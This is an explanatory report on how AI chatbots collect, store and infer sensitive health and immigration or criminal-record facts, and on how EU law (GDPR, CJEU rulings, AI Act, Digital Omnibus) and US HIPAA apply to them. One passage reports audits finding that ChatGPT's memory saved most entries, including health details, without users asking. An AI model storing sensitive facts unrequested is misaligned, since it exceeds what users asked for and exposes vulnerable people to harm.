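# Health Data, Legal Status and AI: The Privacy Risks of Collecting and Inferring Sensitive Attributes

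## Sensitive attributes and how AI systems come to hold them

A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person that can cause them serious harm if exposed. This report covers two kinds, health and legal status. Legal status here means a person's immigration or citizenship status, or their record of criminal charges and convictions. AI systems hold many such facts, especially the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use. People often provide these facts, but systems sometimes infer them from other data. Privacy law developed around data that people provide, with rules on collection, consent and security. Those rules are harder to apply when a system infers a diagnosis or an expired visa, perhaps from records with the names removed.

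### A clinic letter and a visa form

Tomás Rivas is a fictional 46-year-old who lives in Fresno, works nights in a packing plant and has type 2 diabetes. His visa has expired and he is applying for permission to stay. He pastes a letter from his clinic into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and asks what it means. The letter contains his name, birth date, patient number, latest blood sugar result and new insulin dose. Then he asks for help with his immigration form. The form has a question about arrests, so he mentions a shoplifting charge from nine years ago that a court dismissed.

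His prompts, the messages he sends to the chatbot, now contain both kinds of sensitive attribute, health data and legal status. Health data includes any information about a person's physical or mental health or the care they receive, so the insulin dose and the clinic's name count, not just a diagnosis. Legal status includes the expired visa and the old charge, even though the charge didn't lead to a conviction.

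ChatGPT keeps a user's conversations in their chat history, on OpenAI's servers. How long they stay depends on the provider's terms and sometimes on a court order. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviews the main chatbot companies' terms as of September 2025. At that time, even ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" mode kept text for up to 30 days. In May 2025, a US federal court had ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted.

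The chatbot may also copy facts from the chat into its memory, a store of notes about the user that it draws on in later conversations, though Tomás never asked it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States, and found that only 4% followed a request to remember something. Health details appeared in the memories of 35% of the users, although OpenAI's documentation described a system trained not to store sensitive information unless asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) similarly found that 95% of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were created without a request. Both teams looked for requests by searching the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", so they will have missed some, but hardly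 enough to change the finding that most entries were unrequested.

The share of this memory that concerns health is less certain. Zaman and Hoque put it at 41% of entries, but most of those entries held background such as age or occupation. The language model that sorted the entries also rated 82% of all entries as carrying no privacy risk.

Both audits describe an older memory system. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new one, which its *Dreaming* presents as a more scalable way to synthesise memory. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that the new memory can include inferences about the user, and that OpenAI acknowledges the memory summary page may not show everything the memory contains.

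Suppose Tomás now links his clinic's patient portal to ChatGPT. US users have been able to do this since July 2026, when OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature. With his permission, ChatGPT can then use his medications, lab results and recent visits in any conversation where they seem relevant. At launch, it asked before each use by default. For connections made since September 2026, OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* gives the default as "Allow low-risk actions", which is two steps above "Always ask" in the list of settings. If he disconnects the portal, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but any details already in a chat remain until he deletes that chat.

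How a blood sugar result reaches the system matters most for training. OpenAI promises not to train its models on connected records or on conversations that use them. That promise does not cover a letter pasted by hand into a chat that doesn't use connected records. Such a chat follows the user's general training setting, and Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025, OpenAI's default for free and Plus accounts was to train unless the user opted out. Even after an opt-out, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer could release the whole conversation for training.

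Finally, ChatGPT can pass information to third-party services the user has connected, and OpenAI describes checks meant to ensure that such sharing matches the request. Chats can also reach third parties through a court order or theft. Tomás's doctor has a duty of confidentiality that does not apply to the chatbot. For this consumer product, OpenAI also does not offer the contract that US health privacy law requires between a clinic and a company that handles patient records on its behalf.

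The harm to Tomás from exposure depends on who learns what. An immigration agency that learns of his expired visa can start deportation proceedings, and the clinic letter would help the agency find him because it links him to an address and a place he regularly visits. An employer who learns that his visa has expired may dismiss him, and in the United States losing a job often means losing health insurance. A life insurer that learns of his diabetes may charge him more or refuse to cover him. Tomás would face less stigma than someone with HIV or an addiction, though colleagues in a small workplace might still hold the shoplifting charge against him.

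Patients can be harmed even if no data leaks. If Tomás believes, even mistakenly, that clinic records reach immigration officers, he may stop going to the clinic, and untreated diabetes damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

### Four routes into the system

*The person states the fact.* This is the most direct route, and a common one. Zaman and Hoque also used a language model to classify 179,057 donated ChatGPT conversations, and it labelled 21% as containing personal health information. The donors were crowdworkers, and the study left out the lightest users, so the figure may not hold for all users. Two people checked 200 of the model's judgements and agreed with 94%. Tomás can scroll back through his chats to see what he has stated, but he cannot see what other people have stated about him. His sister, for example, might paste in the same letter to ask how to help him. ChatGPT's health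 feature also invites users to add their family's medical history, which puts relatives' illnesses into an account they may not know exists.

*An institution uploads or connects records.* A clinic might use AI software to draft its letters, or a benefits office might run applications through a model that looks for errors. Tomás can see a connection he made himself, but when the clinic makes it, he may get a line in a privacy notice and has no screen where he can check what the software received.

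*Training data contains the fact.* Developers train models on huge numbers of web pages, which can include forum posts, news reports and court records, and in some cases on users' chats. Mireshghallah and Li point out that the people who wrote or appear in public web text never consented to this use. People can rarely tell whether the training data includes facts about them. Tomás has no practical way to search a company's training data for his name, and a post he once wrote under a nickname would be even harder to find.

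*The system infers the fact.* Suppose Tomás had never pasted the letter, but had asked whether metformin is safe to take before a night shift and, on another day, which banks open accounts without a Social Security number. Metformin is mainly a diabetes drug, and the banking question hints at his immigration status without settling it. Working out an undisclosed fact this way is called attribute inference, and experiments have tested how well language models do it. Tomás would learn of the inference only if it appeared in an answer or on the memory page. It may also be wrong, since a US citizen could ask the banking question for a neighbour. A wrong guess about legal status can do harm too.

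### Taking the name off

The usual way to make a sensitive record safer is to separate the information in it from the person's identity. Five terms describe how this separation works and how it fails.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifier | A detail that names a person by itself | Tomás's full name, phone number or patient number |
| Quasi-identifier | A detail that does not name a person alone but can in combination | His birth date, postcode or sex |
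| De-identification | Removing or masking identifiers in a record so that others can use or share it with less risk | The clinic blacks out his name and patient number before a researcher reads the letter |
| Pseudonymised data | Data with codes or handles in place of direct identifiers, which extra information can link back to the person | The letter sits in a file marked P-4471, and the clinic keeps the list that matches codes to patients |
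| Re-identification | Linking a de-identified or pseudonymous record to the person it is about | Someone matches the birth date and postcode in file P-4471 to Tomás's social media profile |

De-identifying free text is harder than deleting a column from a spreadsheet, because people mention identifying details in the middle of sentences. Software had automatically removed account details from the chats Zaman and Hoque studied and replaced names, places and phone numbers in the messages with generic placeholders. Even so, their model later flagged 632 conversations for direct clinical identifiers such as patient numbers, and about 3,300 for naming a hospital or doctor. Either the redaction missed some details or the model flagged conversations based on the words around the placeholders. Before printing examples, the two researchers used a model to replace the remaining ages, cities and hospital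 names with invented ones.

### The safeguards and the routes they were built for

Data minimisation means collecting, using and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. It was designed for organisations that build forms and databases, so it suits institutional records. Tomás's clinic needs his blood sugar results but has little reason to record his visa status. The principle is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its purpose changes with each request and users can type anything into it.

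Explicit consent is an express, informed and freely given statement agreeing to a specific use of sensitive data. It applies when people disclose the fact themselves, because they are there to be asked. Linking the patient portal includes such a step. Pasting the letter probably does not, since Tomás would not think he had agreed to anything beyond getting an answer.

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not use data in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. It applies to organisations that already hold records and may be tempted to find new uses for them. A clinic that collected addresses to post letters would break the rule by sharing them for an unrelated purpose, unless the law made an exception.

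Breach protection covers the security measures that keep data from being lost, altered, or seen by unauthorized people, and the duty to tell people when those measures fail. It applies to stored data no matter who supplied it, but it does not protect against a company or agency that has permission to see the data.

None of the four rules was designed with inference in mind. Minimisation limits what an organisation collects, but an organisation can infer a fact without collecting it. Consent requires asking people, but nobody asks Tomás whether the system may conclude that he has diabetes. The rules also fit training data scraped from the web badly, because the developer has no contact with the people in it. Lawmakers and courts have partly extended the rules to both cases, further in Europe than in the United States.

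### How many people ask, and what evidence there is

Questions like Tomás's are common. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT. In January it had given a daily figure of more than 40 million, which Healthcare Dive reported along with an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million questions a week about health insurance. These are OpenAI's own counts, and the weekly figure for people asking health questions cannot be compared with the daily one to measure growth.

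Independent surveys have measured how many adults in the United States use AI for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and that 18% of all adults use them for health matters they are uncomfortable talking about. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in February and March that 32% of adults had turned to AI for health advice in the past year, and that 13% of all adults had put personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, into an AI tool. West Health (2026), working with the polling company Gallup, found a lower figure of one in four in interviews from late 2025. The surveys worded their questions differently, which may explain part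 of the rise from a quarter to a third. These figures cover only health, so they don't show how many people ask a chatbot about a visa or a criminal charge.

Different kinds of evidence establish different things about what happens to sensitive facts. Legal texts and rulings establish what the holder of data must do, which may differ from what it does. Theory can prove that a method of hiding names must fail under stated assumptions, but not that anyone has exploited the failure. A controlled experiment measures how often an attack works when researchers choose the data and already know the right answers. Records of breaches and of company practice describe real events, but only those that came to light. Surveys record what people believe and report about themselves, and people forget what they have typed. One documented case, in which US health records went to immigration enforcement, shows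 in detail how a transfer can happen but not how common such transfers are.

Researchers have also studied some privacy risks far more than others. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with models that repeat their training data or with protecting data from direct leaks. The remaining 8% covered inference, leaks through AI agents and the piecing together of scattered public facts. Inference, the route that the safeguards fit worst, is therefore also where the evidence is most limited.

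## European law on collecting, consent and breaches

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Since May 2018 it has applied to organisations based in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU, including American chatbot companies with European users. It does not protect Tomás in Fresno, so suppose that he lives in Hamburg instead, pastes the same clinic letter into the chatbot, and mentions the same expired visa and dismissed charge.

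The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, from collecting and storing it to drawing conclusions from it. The chatbot company is the controller for what it does with Tomás's chats. If his sister pastes in the letter, the GDPR exempts her use as a household activity, but still applies to the company's.

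### What the company may collect and keep

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller must specify its purpose before it collects any data (purpose limitation) and collect only the data it needs for that purpose (data minimisation). It also needs one of six legal grounds under Article 6, such as consent, a contract with the person or a legal obligation. AI companies often rely on the ground of "legitimate interests", which lets a company process data without consent if it needs the data to pursue a lawful interest and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

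The amount of data a company may collect therefore depends on its purpose. To explain the clinic letter, the chatbot needs the blood sugar result and the insulin dose but not the patient number. Remembering the dose for later conversations and training a model on the chat are separate purposes, and the company has to justify each one. However, the company writes its own list of purposes. If it could write "improving our services", almost any data would look necessary.

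A Lithuanian case shows how closely a court can examine necessity. To fight corruption, Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. Its ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, found that publishing the name seemed to go beyond what was strictly necessary. A generic mention of a spouse and their relevant interests would have been enough. The commission argued that it had too few staff to check every declaration, but the Court did not accept a lack of resources as a justification.

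A law that requires disclosure overrides purpose limitation. Under Germany's Residence Act, most public offices, though not schools, must notify the immigration authority when they learn through their work that someone is living in the country without permission. A private chatbot company has no such duty, but it may have to hand over records if a court orders it to.

### Health, convictions and immigration status

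Health data has the strictest rules. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. The ban also covers data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identifies a person. A legitimate interest does not lift the ban. The exceptions listed in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* include explicit consent, vital interests, health care, research, and data that people have manifestly made public. The health care exception generally requires a professional with a duty of secrecy, so Tomás's clinic can use it but a general chatbot cannot. The chatbot company would most obviously rely on explicit consent.

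Ordinary consent can be any clear affirmative act, but explicit consent requires something like ticking a box beside a sentence that names the use. In a ruling on online pharmacies, the CJEU (2024) said the company must describe that use in an "accurate, comprehensive and easily understandable manner". Consent must also be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. An immigration office could rarely rely on an applicant's consent, because someone who fears deportation cannot freely refuse.

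Under Article 10, an organisation may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. Consent alone is not enough unless national law makes it so, as Dutch law does. In a 2019 case, *GC and Others*, the Court held that information about a prosecution is covered even if the prosecution did not establish an offence, so the rule also protects Tomás's dismissed charge. A chatbot company cannot know in advance which users will mention an old charge, and no EU-wide exception lets it rely on their consent.

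Immigration status is on neither list, so usually only the ordinary rules protect it, which require a legal ground, a specific purpose, minimisation and security. The stricter articles sometimes apply indirectly. A visa file may reveal ethnic origin, for example, and Germany treats some unlawful residence as a crime, so a record of it there may fall under Article 10. European regulators also list asylum seekers as a vulnerable group in their guidance, which makes it more likely that a controller must carry out a formal risk assessment before processing their data. But there is no default ban, so a company could rely on legitimate interests to store the fact that Tomás's visa has expired, without his explicit consent, even though exposure could get him deported.

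### Data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly

Three CJEU rulings apply Article 9 to data from which a company could infer a diagnosis, even if the company never sees one.

The first was the Lithuanian case. A spouse's name is not sensitive in itself, but together with the official's name it can reveal sexual orientation. Article 9 bans processing data "revealing" some facts, such as political opinions, and data "concerning" others, such as health and sexual orientation. The Court acknowledged that "concerning" seems to suggest a more direct link between the data and the fact, but it applied one broad rule to the whole list. Under that rule, data counts as sensitive if someone can work out a sensitive fact from it by comparison or deduction.

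Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, concerned browsing history. Germany's competition authority had prohibited Meta, which owns Facebook, from combining people's activity elsewhere on the internet with their Facebook accounts without consent. Other websites and apps had built in Meta's programming tools, and Meta matched the resulting records of visits to its users' accounts, according to Hamburg's data protection regulator (Datenschutz Hamburg, 2023). The CJEU held that this is special category processing whenever the data can reveal a listed fact about the user or anyone else. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives visits to gay dating sites and health-related websites as examples. The Court also held that visiting such a site does not manifestly make the fact public.

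Under the Meta ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the ban also covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. This matters for training data because text scraped from the web in bulk fits that description well.

The pharmacy ruling of October 2024, C-21/23, concerned a German pharmacist who sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist needed customers' consent to process their health data. The pharmacist held names, delivery addresses and order details, and any of the buyers might have been shopping for someone else. The CJEU still classed the orders as health data, because each one links a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person. A probable link is enough, whether or not the conclusion is correct or the seller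 wanted to draw it. The Court also allowed national law to let competitors sue over such violations, so a regulator or patient need not act first.

On this reasoning, when Tomás asks whether metformin is safe before a night shift, the question and his account details together are health data, even if he is asking for a neighbour. His question about opening a bank account without residence papers does not get the same protection. The rulings broaden what falls within the listed categories but add no new ones, so an inferred immigration status remains ordinary personal data.

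### Does this make almost all data sensitive?

Lawyers objected to the broad reading from the start. The law firm Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* points out that the Court could have read "concerning" more narrowly, so that a name like Max or Alex would be just a name. The Court's answer was that the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal". This is a good argument for health data, but a weaker one for sexual orientation, which the GDPR does not define.

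The harder problem is deciding which data should not count as sensitive. Truth on the Market (2023), a law and economics blog, criticised the Meta ruling for giving little guidance on when merely visiting a website reveals something sensitive. A supermarket order with gluten-free bread may point to coeliac disease, and a phone that spends three mornings a week at a dialysis centre points to kidney failure. In the pharmacy case, the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, thought the conclusions about buyers' health were too uncertain to count, but Bird & Bird note that the Court disagreed. CEE Legal Matters interprets the ruling as still requiring context and reliable conclusions about a person's health. That limit would be sensible, but it is hard to find in a judgment that accepts probability, disregards accuracy and sets no threshold.

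AI makes it harder to decide which data is sensitive. If data is sensitive whenever someone could deduce a diagnosis from it, a better model turns ordinary data into health data even though the company has collected nothing new. Taken literally, the rule would require explicit consent for most chat logs and browsing histories.

A narrow rule would have a worse flaw, though. A company could compile a list of people who probably have diabetes, sell it to insurers, and stay outside Article 9 because it had never recorded a diagnosis. The objection to a broad rule is convincing for free text, where nobody can predict what a message will reveal, but much less so for an order of a named medicine or for a company that infers health information and uses it.

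### When data without names is still personal data

These duties apply only to personal data, which is data relating to an identified or identifiable person. Data is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use (summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2025). Pseudonymised data is harder to classify, because one organisation holds the key to re-identifying people and another may not.

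The Court dealt with that situation in September 2025, in a dispute over Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution*, Deloitte had no access to the registration data and could not link a comment to its writer. Several writers complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

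The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that pseudonymised data may fall outside data protection law for a recipient that cannot identify the people it describes. But the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. Data Protection Report (2025) adds that the comments would have been personal data for Deloitte too if it had held the key or could have identified the commenters by cross-checking other information. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

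If Tomás's clinic sends file P-4471, which contains his letter, to an AI developer, the clinic must still tell him and still needs an exception under Article 9. The developer may have no obligations to him if it cannot work out who he is. That condition may be hard to meet, because a clinic letter contains far more to cross-check than a comment about bank shares, and language models have made cross-checking easier.

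### When a model counts as anonymous

A trained model contains numerical weights rather than rows of patient records. Hamburg's data protection regulator therefore argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected that as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024. Because models can memorise parts of their training data, it said regulators should judge each model separately.

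In the Board's view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that anyone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, through queries. Regulators should consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as records of how it filtered the training data, details of any use of differential privacy (a mathematical limit on one person's influence on the model), and the results of simulated attacks.

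Anonymity matters most when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If the finished model still contains personal data, the violation can make its later use unlawful too. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, although it still applies to any new personal data that users type in. The Board did not analyse Article 9 and only restated the article's ban on processing sensitive data and the Meta ruling's point about mixed data sets. A developer whose training data contains patients' forum posts therefore has a test for whether the finished model is anonymous, but little guidance on whether it could lawfully collect the posts.

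### Checking for bias without the data

Rules against holding sensitive data can also make discrimination harder to detect. Suppose software for sorting emergency patients misses complications more often in one ethnic group. Its developer can discover this only by comparing error rates between groups, which requires knowing patients' ethnicity. Asking patients for consent to record it helps only partly, because those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

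The main legal obstacle to testing medical AI for bias is Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of sensitive data and has no exception written for bias testing. Critics usually blame the minimisation rule in Article 5, but that article requires data to be adequate as well as limited, and data that cannot reveal a serious error is arguably inadequate for building a medical tool.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, allows the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to process special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must then pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict access to it, keep it from other companies, and delete it once the bias is corrected.

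In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed lowering the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" and extending the exception to other AI systems and the organisations that use them. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments vote, restored strict necessity in its negotiating position, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Parliament approved the amended Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval the same month.

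The exception covers data on health and ethnicity but not legal status, because it applies only to the categories in Article 9 of the GDPR. A developer that wants to test whether its software treats people with convictions unfairly still needs authorisation under Article 10. To run the same test for immigration status, it needs only an ordinary legal ground and a good reason to hold the data.

### Security and breach notice

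Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, for example encryption and regular testing. If personal data leaks, the controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach under Article 33, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high. It need not tell them if, for example, it had encrypted the data so that a thief cannot read it.

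The theft of a chat history containing Tomás's insulin dose and expired visa should count as a high-risk breach, but the company is the first to assess the risk. It might recognise the danger of exposing his health data and overlook the visa, which no article of the GDPR lists as sensitive.

The company does not have to give any of these notices when it makes an inference itself. If staff with permission to analyse chats conclude that Tomás has diabetes, they may violate Article 9, but they have not breached security. Tomás has a right under Article 15 to a copy of his data, including the company's conclusions about him, but he would have to suspect that there was something to ask for.

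### The proposed Digital Omnibus

The bias amendments were part of a larger package, the Digital Omnibus, whose other part would amend the GDPR. The Commission published that proposal on 19 November 2025, and the Council announced its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the Council's text.

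| Subject | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Covers anyone identifiable by means that someone is reasonably likely to use | Data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if another can | Definition unchanged, but a new Article 25a covers pseudonymised data |
| Legal ground for AI | Companies often rely on legitimate interests, but lawyers dispute this | New Article 88c confirms legitimate interests for developing and operating AI | New Article 88bis does the same |
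| Special category data in AI training | Prohibited without an Article 9 exception | New exception for data that remains in training sets or models | Narrower exception for incidental leftovers |
| Breach notice to the regulator | Within 72 hours, unless risk is unlikely | Within 96 hours, only if risk is high | Within 96 hours, only if risk is high |

None of this is law yet. Parliament has an equal say with the Council, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after it does.

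The two texts are closer on personal data than the table suggests. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the Commission's definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council kept the old definition, but its Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as not personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone. If that party passed the data to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again. The GDPR would always apply to a company that processes the data on a controller's behalf.

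An earlier draft of the Commission's proposal, leaked in November 2025, would have limited special category data under Article 9 to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, undoing the three rulings on inference. The Commission dropped that idea before publication. The published proposal requires developers to try to keep special category data out of training sets and to remove any they find. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they must instead stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. According to Cornelißen, the version from the Council of the EU covers only data that is in the training set incidentally, and excuses a company from deletion where deletion is technically impossible. In earlier comments published by the Council, Latvia objected that an exception for AI alone abandons the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

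The Council reversed its position on Article 88c, which concerns legitimate interests. It rejected the article in its April 2026 draft, Agence Europe (2026) reported, although the EDPB and the EDPS had supported it with safeguards. The June draft also left it out. Supporters of reform were dismayed, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the move of much of the reform into non-binding explanations and regulators' guidance. The Council had restored the article by October.

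Supporters argue mainly that the changes would cut costs and make the law more certain. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister whose government chaired the negotiations, said in a Council statement quoted by White that the measures would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness. For AI training, the change would settle a legal dispute over a practice companies already follow. That might help European developers, who are less able than Google or Meta to absorb years of litigation.

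The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, expects the opposite. Its *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" that would let companies train AI on decades of chats and social media posts without asking anyone. Noyb argues that the largest American companies would benefit most because they hold the most data. It also points out that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, already apply.

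noyb goes further and argues that the text would make AI processing lawful automatically. Cornelißen disagrees: the new article relies on the existing ground of legitimate interests, so a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people in the data. If that reading holds, noyb's claim is too strong. Its point about the safeguards is better. Tomás cannot usefully object to training on a forum post if he has no way of learning that the company has it.

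The Council's text would also widen the gap in protection between his blood sugar result and his expired visa. A developer that found the blood sugar result in its training data would have to delete it or keep it out of the model's answers. The developer would have no such duty for the visa, because Article 9 does not cover immigration status. It could keep that information on the ground of legitimate interests, subject to the balancing test and to any objection from him, though he is unlikely to know he should object.

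## United States law on health data and immigration status

In Fresno, Tomás has no general privacy law like the GDPR to rely on. The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), protects medical information depending on who holds it. It covers his clinic letter in the clinic's files but not the copy he pastes into ChatGPT. Consumer protection law and state laws fill part of that gap, and some states, including California, also treat immigration status as sensitive.

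### The same letter in two places

HIPAA applies only to "covered entities" and their business associates, the companies that handle patient records for them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, lists three kinds of covered entity in *Covered entities*: health plans, most health care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert health data into standard formats.

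If Tomás's clinic hires an AI company to draft letters from patient records, the company becomes a business associate, and the two must sign a business associate agreement. Under the terms HHS sets out, the company may use the records only as the contract allows or the law requires. It must secure them, report breaches to the clinic, hold subcontractors to the same terms and, where feasible, return or destroy the records when the contract ends. The government can penalise the company directly.

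OpenAI signs these agreements for products such as ChatGPT for Healthcare but not for consumer ChatGPT, according to IntuitionLabs' *Is ChatGPT HIPAA Compliant?* OpenAI could therefore hold two copies of the same letter, one from the clinic and one from Tomás, and HIPAA would cover only the clinic's copy. HIPAA protects personal details in a patient's file, so it would also cover a note about his visa in the clinic's records.

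Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the privacy advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), is quoted in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) as warning that connecting medical records to ChatGPT "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records". This is true of ChatGPT's copy, but the clinic's copy stays protected. No federal law sets detailed rules for what OpenAI does with the letter. Geoghegan goes too far, though, when she argues in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that only the company's promises bind it, especially for a user in California.

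More patient records will soon move to consumer health apps. A new HIPAA rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) reports that the rule gives providers 15 days to answer a patient's request for records, down from 30, and makes transfers to personal health apps free. Tomás would get his results sooner, but each transfer to a consumer app puts another copy outside HIPAA.

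### How much a clinic may share

HIPAA's version of data minimisation is the "minimum necessary" standard. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a covered entity must take reasonable steps to limit the information it uses, discloses and requests to the minimum needed for the purpose. It must decide which staff need which kinds of information, set standard limits for routine disclosures and review unusual ones individually. It may not disclose an entire medical record unless it can justify doing so. Billing software, for example, may need the date and type of Tomás's appointment but not his doctor's notes about his mood.

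The standard does not apply when a provider requests or receives information for treatment, when the patient authorises a disclosure, or when another law requires one. Hospitals may also let everyone involved in a patient's treatment see the whole record, so the standard probably does little to limit what an AI assistant receives when it helps a doctor choose an insulin dose. The proposal for the new HIPAA rule included another exception for disclosures to health plans that coordinate an individual's care, according to NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS.

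If someone without authority obtains unencrypted patient records, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The clinic must tell the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the clinic must also tell HHS by the same deadline, which is much later than the GDPR's. Greig (2026) reports in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* that the Senate passed a bill in the autumn of 2026 that would require health care companies to adopt protections such as multifactor authentication and to state the number of victims in breach notices.

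### Two ways to de-identify a record

A clinic can remove patient data from HIPAA's coverage by de-identifying it. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR), the regulation on de-identification, allows two methods.

Under Safe Harbor, the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier of the patient or of their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, internet addresses and full-face photographs. The clinic must reduce dates tied to the patient to the year and group ages over 89 together. It must remove the names of places smaller than a state and other geographic details at that level, but it can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The clinic must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information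 could identify someone.

Safe Harbor would remove Tomás's name, patient number, exact birth date and appointment date from his letter. The letter could still describe a 46-year-old man with type 2 diabetes in a ZIP code starting with 937, and include his blood sugar result, insulin dose and doctor's name. If the doctor had written that his visa had expired, the letter could keep that too, because immigration status is not one of the 18 identifiers that Safe Harbor lists. The letter would therefore keep most of the facts that could harm him if someone worked out who he was.

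The "actual knowledge" condition adds less protection than it might seem to. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) gives the example of a patient whose record lists his occupation as former president of the state university. A hospital that noticed this would have to remove the occupation. But a hospital that only knows of studies showing how to re-identify patients does not have actual knowledge. HHS wanted a simple method and did not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient had such skills. This reasoning was easier to defend in 2012, before anyone could ask a language model to compare a clinical note with public posts.

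Under the other method, Expert Determination, someone with statistical expertise must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", whether the recipient uses the data alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. HIPAA requires no particular degree and sets no numerical threshold for the risk. An expert can allow details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as exact treatment dates, which researchers need in order to study how quickly a drug works. The expert can also remove details that Safe Harbor would leave in, which makes the method better suited to free text, provided that the expert's assumptions about the recipient are correct.

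HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk, but HIPAA no longer restricts the data once it meets either standard. Under HIPAA, the clinic can then sell it to an AI developer for training without asking or telling patients, and without a contract forbidding re-identification. HIPAA applies again if the clinic or its business associate re-identifies a patient, but it does not bind an outside developer that does the same. California separately prohibits re-identifying such patient data. A business associate may also de-identify records for its own use if its agreement with the clinic allows it, so the agreement can determine whether an AI supplier may train on the clinic's letters.

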